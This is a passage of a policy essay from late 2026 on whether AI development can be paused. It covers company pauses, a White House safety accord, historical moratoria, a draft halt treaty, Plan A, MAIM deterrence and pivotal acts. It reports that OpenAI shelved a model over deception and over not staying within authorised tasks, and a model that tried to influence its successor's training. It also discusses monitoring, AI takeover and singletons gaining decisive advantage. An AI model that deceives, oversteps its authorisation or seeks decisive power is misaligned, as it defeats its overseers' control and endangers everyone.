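The two companies partly met Sacks's test. In the following eleven weeks, OpenAI held back a model and Anthropic delayed a training run, though outsiders estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. In August, *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) had suggested that the market would probably react strongly if a listed company paused as OpenAI had. Anthropic's investors now have a direct interest in how often it pauses.

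### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
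- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these terms requires a company to slow down or to stop when a rival does, and the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei said it was only "a start".

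The accord still spread commitments to closer monitoring. Two months earlier, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection in its security tests, and OpenAI had not applied its closest monitoring to every training run that used tools. Both companies changed this after their own accidents. In the accord, competitors that had disclosed no such accident promised the same general kind of monitoring. Safety measures are easier to copy than a pause because a company can add them and keep building. However, the accord leaves it to the signatories to make sure that the measures work.

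### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

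In this case OpenAI acted on evidence about its own model, and other companies did not have to work out what a rival's accident meant for them. No other leading developer is known to have withdrawn a model in response, and without the detailed test results they would have struggled to tell whether their own models had the same fault. OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales of its newest model and stayed near the front of the field. Companies that see this may be more willing to hold back a release, but a delay this short would do little to slow the field even if they all copied it.

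### How companies' safety policies treat rivals

Leading developers publish policies that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Several of these policies depend on what competitors do.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted by Firstpost. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it judges both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition makes sense because a pause by a company in second place achieves almost nothing. But rivals can infer from it that Anthropic may resume once they catch up, which gives them a reason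 to hurry.

In June Anthropic proposed a different condition for stopping. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and said a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic took treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause by the competition would be convenient for a company already earning billions,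 because its revenue would keep coming in.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers take them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do.

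These policies therefore allow a company to loosen its precautions in response to a reckless rival, but do not require it to pause when a rival is cautious. OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to such a requirement. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI has never invoked the promise.

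A company could promise to match any pause of up to sixty days by a competitor of similar standing, provided that outside evaluators confirmed the pause and the evidence behind it. The company that stopped first would then know in advance that the other would pause too. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit could do the checking.

### Three earlier attempts

The best example of one laboratory's caution spreading to a whole field comes from genetic engineering. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974 new methods had made such work much easier, and Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until they understood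 the hazards better. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference, and no researcher in open science is known to have broken it.

The moratorium on genetic engineering experiments was easier to achieve than an AI pause would be. It covered only certain experiments, and scientists soon had a date for reconsidering it. Most of them depended on public funding bodies that supported the request, and the researchers themselves might have been the first to fall ill. Hardly any commercial money was at stake, as Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. Even so, the moratorium did not reach everyone. In the same years, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

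Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on uranium fission secret because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported related work. In April the group published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the military possibilities. By then the New York group had also published its results.

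Secrecy worked better the following year, when American physicists set up a committee and the journals agreed to send it sensitive papers before printing them. Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret, while German physicists measured impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American fission papers had vanished from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. If a company stopped releasing AI systems, outsiders could wrongly suspect that it was continuing in secret unless they could tell that its research had stopped too.

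The third attempt was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, although Musk had incorporated xAI earlier that month. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

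Berg's group had already given up some of its own experiments when it asked others to do the same. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop, and the letter warned about future systems without identifying a specific fault that other laboratories could look for. Szilard's group withheld its own results, but the danger he described was that a rival would succeed, and Joliot-Curie could not prevent that by staying silent if others published first. The AI companies of 2026 are closer to Berg's position in one respect, because they have had accidents and can show others what went wrong.

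### What a costly pause would tell rivals

None of the 2026 pauses fully tested whether one company's shutdown leads others to stop, because each was partial and most ended within weeks. A leading company would send a much stronger signal if it stopped all work on more capable models for a year, because it would give up revenue and probably its lead, and outsiders know that few companies would do this for publicity.

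A leader's pause is stronger evidence of a flaw when pausing requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader's new model is catastrophically flawed, and believes its own model would share any such flaw. Suppose also that a leader that had found the flaw would pause 60% of the time, while one that had not found it would pause only 5% of the time because of the sacrifice involved. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the rival should raise its estimate from 5% to 39% when it sees the pause. If pausing required so little sacrifice that a leader without a flaw would do it 40% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 7%.

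The difference could change what the rival does. In the game described earlier, in which a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good, a developer that put the risk above 10% would stop building even if no one else did. A pause that sets the leader back a lot raises the rival's estimate past that point, while one that sets it back little does not. The effect is weaker if the rival blames the leader's carelessness. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that it shares the flaw, its estimate of its own risk stays just under 10% even after the more damaging pause, and it keeps building. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a company that pauses would benefit from proving that the fault is common.

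The opposing view is that a long pause gives competitors the lead and achieves little else. Kaplan's remark in February was a version of this view, and Sacks and other critics argued in September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. A company that paused would also have less money for safety research and less influence over other developers, and it would no longer be the first to see what new models can do.

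How long a company's pause could delay dangerous capabilities depends on how likely others are to follow. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its American rivals and eight months ahead of China, and pauses for a year. The pause delays dangerous capabilities by two months if nobody follows, by eight if the American companies do, and by twelve if China does too. If the chances of these outcomes are 75%, 20% and 5%, the average delay is 3.7 months, nearly double the two months the company could achieve alone. Most of that average comes from the one case in four in which others follow, so a company that ignores this possibility will undervalue a pause. But if it assumes that others will follow and they don't, it could lose its lead and delay dangerous capabilities by only two months.

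The opposing view also has to account for the influence a company has by racing. Amodei thinks Anthropic spreads good practices more effectively by being in the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He believes the better practices are still badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify drawing others into the race toward superintelligence. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can still encourage good practices from second place, so it would keep some of that influence if it slowed down.

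A company could stop in a way that makes others more likely to follow. It could first try every fix it knew, so that rivals could not say it had given up too early, and then show the results to outside evaluators and other companies' safety teams. It could also find out privately whether other chief executives were worried about their own models. A trusted go-between might collect confidential statements from them and reveal these only if at least two were willing to discuss a pause, so that no one would look weak for speaking first. Chinese developers would be harder to convince, since some Chinese experts already see the American debate as a way to hold their country back. They would need a test they could run on their own models and results they could check without trusting an American company.

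## What stopping development everywhere would require

If one company pauses, AI development stops only if its rivals choose to pause too. A worldwide halt would require governments to make every developer stop and check that they had. Nobody has tried this with AI, but in November 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement for such a halt. It has fifteen articles, with numerical limits and a commentary on earlier treaties. They want the halt to last until researchers have solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, which could take decades.

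### The two core members

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body under the Council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and update the limits. In an emergency the technical body's head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

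The American and Chinese governments come first because most frontier developers are in their territory and few other states could withstand pressure from both. But an agreement between them alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a developer elsewhere would probably catch up a couple of years into a joint one. A halt of decades therefore has to cover every country where someone could train large models.

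Taiwan poses a special difficulty because its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

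### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone planning a permitted run of more than 10^22 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
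- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting the number of operations used in training instead, because inspectors can count them. They set the main limit below the level at which they expected danger, since better methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer operations. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the great naval powers scrap dozens of warships.

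The limit of 10^23 FLOP addresses published models. Governments cannot collect every downloaded copy, but they can forbid anyone to use much compute to make these models stronger. The technical body could allow larger runs for specific purposes, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### Tracking chips and checking their use

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, and gives each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

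The table gives the time a cluster of each size would take to reach the limits, assuming it runs at half its top speed. It also gives the target date for authorities to have registered all clusters of that size. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each.

| H100s in the cluster | Power used by the chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering it |
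|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The most dangerous clusters are the easiest to find. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. For clusters of a few hundred chips, investigators would depend more on sales records, tips from staff, and police officers posing as buyers or sellers.

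Sixteen H100 chips would take two years to reach the main training limit, which makes cheating at that size impractical. The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would also restrict the use of some published models. Kimi K3, for example, would not fit in a legal unmonitored cluster, because sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, less than half of what it needs. Many smaller open-weight models would fit, and the cluster's owner could secretly give one of them 10^23 FLOP of further training in about ten weeks.

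Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Large training runs require chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Slow cables would therefore let a company serve customers but make large-scale training very difficult. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

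One assumption behind these checks is out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Anthropic now thinks its new models help AI research enough to justify waiting 14 days before using them for that work. A treaty signed today would probably also have to stop people from using finished models to design better ones, which Scher and colleagues warned would be much harder to check.

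### Limits on research

Developers could still build stronger models with a fixed amount of compute by using more efficient methods. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal if it does not make AI more capable in general.

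Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and think that a few hundred of them are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could be limited to approved techniques, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be a sign of illegal research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

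Each part of the agreement has a gap that another part has to cover:

| Part of the agreement | What it stops | What it misses by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training compute | Companies openly training larger models | Secret runs, and better models trained with the same compute |
| Register of chips | Large secret data centres | Illegal training in a declared data centre |
| Checks on chip use | Training disguised as ordinary customer service | Training on chips that nobody declared |
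| Inspectors in chip factories | New chips going to secret sites | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Limits on research | Methods that would make small clusters dangerous | Large runs that use known methods |
| Penalties and force | Open development by a state that refuses to join | Development that nobody has noticed |

### Why the chip supply makes a halt conceivable

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs. In 2025 Nvidia designed most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies made most of the specialized memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

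Existing chips are harder to control than new ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A hidden data centre with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Nobody knows how many of the smuggled chips are in one place. Chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if governments controlled new production, but it would be largest just after the agreement began.

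Better algorithms could weaken the agreement even if every chip stayed where it was. Reliable methods for training across small clusters linked by the internet could also weaken it, since each cluster might be under the 16-chip threshold. The draft treats linked chips as a single cluster if their connections are faster than 25 gigabits a second, well above an ordinary home connection. Developers could try to train over slower links, which is one reason the draft restricts research on how to do so.

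A second supply chain would be another problem. China already makes some notable AI chips of its own, and if it joined an agreement later, inspectors would have more factories to check. In an essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic argues for using the concentrated supply to keep the United States ahead, through tighter controls on exports to China. These controls keep chips in fewer places, which would help a later treaty, but they also give China a reason to build its own factories and to suspect that a halt is meant to make the American lead permanent.

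### A slower alternative: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's own proposal, the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), allows much more development. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones, then move nearly all of them to data centres that each side may inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. These systems stay in guarded data centres and work on alignment while people and other AIs constantly monitor them.

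Plan A has a time limit because its creators expect any agreement to fail eventually. Alexander points out that the main American and Russian nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project expects to find about 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a government secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But cheating would get easier as chips and algorithms kept improving.

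The most important disagreement between the two plans is over whether expert-level AI can safely help solve alignment. Plan A depends on it. Scher and colleagues think early systems of this kind may be impossible to trust or control, and that building them is an irresponsible gamble. If so, Plan A would stop development too late. But if the AI Futures Project is right, a freeze of several decades would give up valuable help and leave more time for the agreement to collapse.

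The draft treaty and Plan A also differ on secrecy. The treaty restricts dangerous research and its publication. Plan A requires all AI research to be open, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes as the plan's main mechanism. Each side could see what the other was doing, and no company could profit much from a discovery that everyone shared.

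A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety measures. Another participant noted that secrecy would not protect the agreement either, because two governments that both knew the algorithm could each run it without telling the other. Neither plan adequately addresses the possibility that someone will discover such an algorithm soon.

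### Why one country might start first

The AI Futures Project also suggests that the United States could begin alone, with the four measures described earlier: a pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, an age limit on models used in AI research, and a ceiling on risk. It proposes introducing them roughly in that order, from the easiest to the hardest to run well, and using either the compute minimums or the age limit, but not both.

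Minimum shares of compute mostly delay progress while AI is still relatively weak, and an age limit on models has more effect later. A risk ceiling could reward particular precautions, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to influence the training of its successor. But it depends on the judgment of assessors, so a government could misuse it against a company it disliked. A rule that applies the same compute percentage to every company would be harder to misuse.

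A government can start before others agree. Its officials would learn how to audit AI companies, and those methods could later become part of an international agreement. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants to avoid disasters. Even if it did not, American rules that keep the United States ahead of China would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% in the project's example.

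The project estimates that a domestic start could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. An international agreement would need auditors both countries accept and stricter checks, because a government can tamper with monitoring equipment in ways that a company probably cannot. If the two countries had to stop suddenly without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could be sure what the other's chips were doing.

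### States that refuse

Under the draft treaty, a country that doesn't join gets no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members can keep both, under supervision, which is the main reward for joining. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or go to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, any member could use force in what the draft calls a "Protective Action", which could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not keep any territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in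 June 2025.

A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and factory equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

These threats are more credible against a small state than against the United States or China. The draft allows surprise visits to suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must first approve each visit by consensus. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a visit to one of its own sites. The other government would then have only its own intelligence, the inspectors already at declared sites, and the option of attacking a nuclear power.

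Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage already restrains rival states without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would fear that it would either succeed or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten their survival, so they would sabotage the project first, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. Every state would expect this response, so none would try to dominate the others with AI.

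The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. A government can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but for MAIM to work it must recognise a dangerous AI project in time and attack first. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival has such a project, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none. An attack prompted by an alarm would then have only about a 27% chance of being aimed at a real project. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, that chance would rise to 79%. Deterrence would therefore work much better with the monitoring that a treaty provides.

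MAIM may also make states more secretive, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to bury its data centres, spread them out, or finish before anyone notices. Bombing a data centre does not destroy what the researchers know, and copies of the weights may be elsewhere. It is also unclear what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance. Scher and colleagues think that spelling out the threat and the forbidden activities makes deterrence more effective and harder to abuse.

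Plan A includes a related threat, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls "a version of MAIM" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down. It might do this with a remote switch, or the new data centres might be in a third country, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This is somewhat less dangerous than MAIM because both sides agree to it beforehand and the targets are machines.

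*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the monitoring and the threats in detail but barely covers how the two governments would make decisions. The governments would certainly disagree about whether some new system was too dangerous, and if their only response to a dispute is to destroy everyone's chips, they will probably tolerate many small violations.

### Objections to a worldwide halt

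Governments have agreed to ban some technologies before anyone used them widely, including laser weapons designed to blind people. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The world survived those failures, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could destroy it. The nuclear precedent suggests that an agreement can delay a technology's spread but may not prevent it permanently. A halt to AI development only has to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, but nobody knows how long that will take.

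Some people expect China to cheat, and Chinese officials presumably expect the same of the United States. Both plans assume that each side would cheat if it could. Alexander thinks China would have good reasons to sign, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. They add that monitoring equipment would raise the cost of each new data centre by perhaps 0.1 to 1%, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly.

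In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that such an agreement can work without trust. Each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes, and trust that the other was not using inspections to spy. He notes that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment. Alexander says the verification technology would take one to two years to prepare. The argument about cheating is therefore partly about timing, and a government that wants a halt in 2028 would need to fund this work now.

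Another objection is that hardware would pile up during a halt, creating what researchers call a hardware overhang, and AI would advance suddenly when the halt ended. If companies kept buying chips to run their existing models, then at the growth rates used earlier (1.5 times a year from better chips and 2.5 times from higher spending), they would have about 50 times as much compute after three years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the first training run after the halt could use more than 1,400 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without a halt, developers would have reached that scale in stages and could have learned from the problems at each one.

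To address this, the draft treaty lets the Council cap chip production at roughly what is needed to replace old chips, and it restricts research on chips and algorithms. If compute stayed level and algorithms improved by only 1.57 times a year, the slowest estimate given earlier, the jump after three years would be less than fourfold. Plan A raises its ceiling gradually and relies on the destruction of chips if the agreement fails. The objection is therefore strong against a halt on training alone, but much weaker if the halt also limits chips and research.

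Existing chips would remain a risk. If governments destroyed them along with the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would leave the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and they accept that anyone who broke the agreement could then move quickly.

A halt would also give governments new powers, which they could abuse. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues in reply that Plan A's rules cover only specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Combining hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one specialised chip works badly, because they exchange data too slowly and have too little memory.

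That is a good answer for chips, but the treaty's research limits are more intrusive because they would restrict what scientists may publish, teach and work on. American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments might then try to monitor everyone's computers. They also argue that, without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. These arguments will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly near.

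Finally, a halt would give up some of AI's benefits. The draft would leave existing chatbots in use and encourage specialised AI for drug discovery, materials and climate research, but Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose useful capabilities, that AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. Alexander claims that Plan A would avoid most of these losses, with very fast economic growth and cures for many diseases in the 2030s. Those benefits depend on the guarded expert-level systems working as planned, so they are much less certain than the losses from a freeze. How serious those losses seem depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will accept a long delay to medical progress, while someone who puts it at 0.01% probably won't.

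### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has proposed a worldwide halt on these terms. The closest any has come is an agreement between the United States and China to talk. Economic officials from the two countries met in New York in September and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about AI that surpasses people. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security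 and Technology, a policy institute, note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two countries also planned to share methods for testing models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

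Scher and colleagues imagine several stages leading to a treaty, with the incident channel in the second. At that stage the two governments would also warn each other about major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems. The third stage would add tests of the chip checks and limits on training. The two governments have not publicly agreed to any of these further measures. A hotline could still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives officials who might later negotiate limits some practice in talking to each other.

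In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The British government rejected such a ban in 2026, and the White House accord of September contains no limit on capabilities.

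## Pivotal acts: one developer using AI to stop the rest

If governments don't halt AI development, a developer worried about its rivals might try to stop them itself. A pivotal act is something one actor does, usually using very capable AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The usual example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. Nobody could do this today, but the idea follows fairly directly from the claim that one developer shutting down achieves little. The researchers who took the idea most seriously now campaign for a worldwide halt.

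### From many developers to one act

The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He argues that one developer deciding not to build AGI doesn't stop the others, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, he argues, weaker ones would build AGI later unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

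A careful developer could instead build only systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that when only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop everyone else.

He applies the same reasoning to safety tests that successfully detect danger. If researchers could look inside a model and see that it was planning to kill them, they could refuse to run it, but that would not teach anyone how to build a safe, more powerful model.

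The argument holds only if developers cannot reach an agreement, a careful developer builds AGI first, and that developer can trust its AI with an enormous task. The developer must also finish the task before its rivals catch up. Yudkowsky wrote of a window of six months to three years, but in late 2026 the leading American companies are usually only a couple of months apart. Unless AI progress became so fast that a short lead in time meant a large lead in ability, the first company would have a few weeks to test its system, choose an act and carry it out. Its nearest rival might be preparing an act of its own.

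### Could one group gain that much power?

A pivotal act might create a singleton, a term Bostrom introduced in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave room for as much variety as a liberal state does. Somebody could create one by gaining a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and using that lead to keep others from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

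Bostrom thought a strong reason to want a good singleton was that it could end dangerous arms races. He also thought a bad one would be worse than a bad government, because people can leave a badly run state, and other states can overtake it, invade it or show its citizens a better example. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, and surveillance technology might make its rule permanent.

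The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal, then threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike and carrying it out if necessary. The United States neither made the threat nor launched a strike, and in 1946 it offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The Soviet Union refused.

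In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the Americans could have dominated the world. One doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States still had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Another thought that no government would accept a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of supremacy, though an AI with a different attitude to risk might.

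Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the discussion, doubted that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage unless it improved very fast and took the world by surprise. If a team with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce a modest fraction of the world's output, and he thought a state was more likely to seize such a firm's assets than to be defeated by it. A company that starts with $100 billion needs only a hundredth of these increases to reach the same size, so the objection is weaker today than it was in 2014. Another participant had argued that a group does not need to outproduce the world if it can dominate a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than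 to war.

### What counts as pivotal

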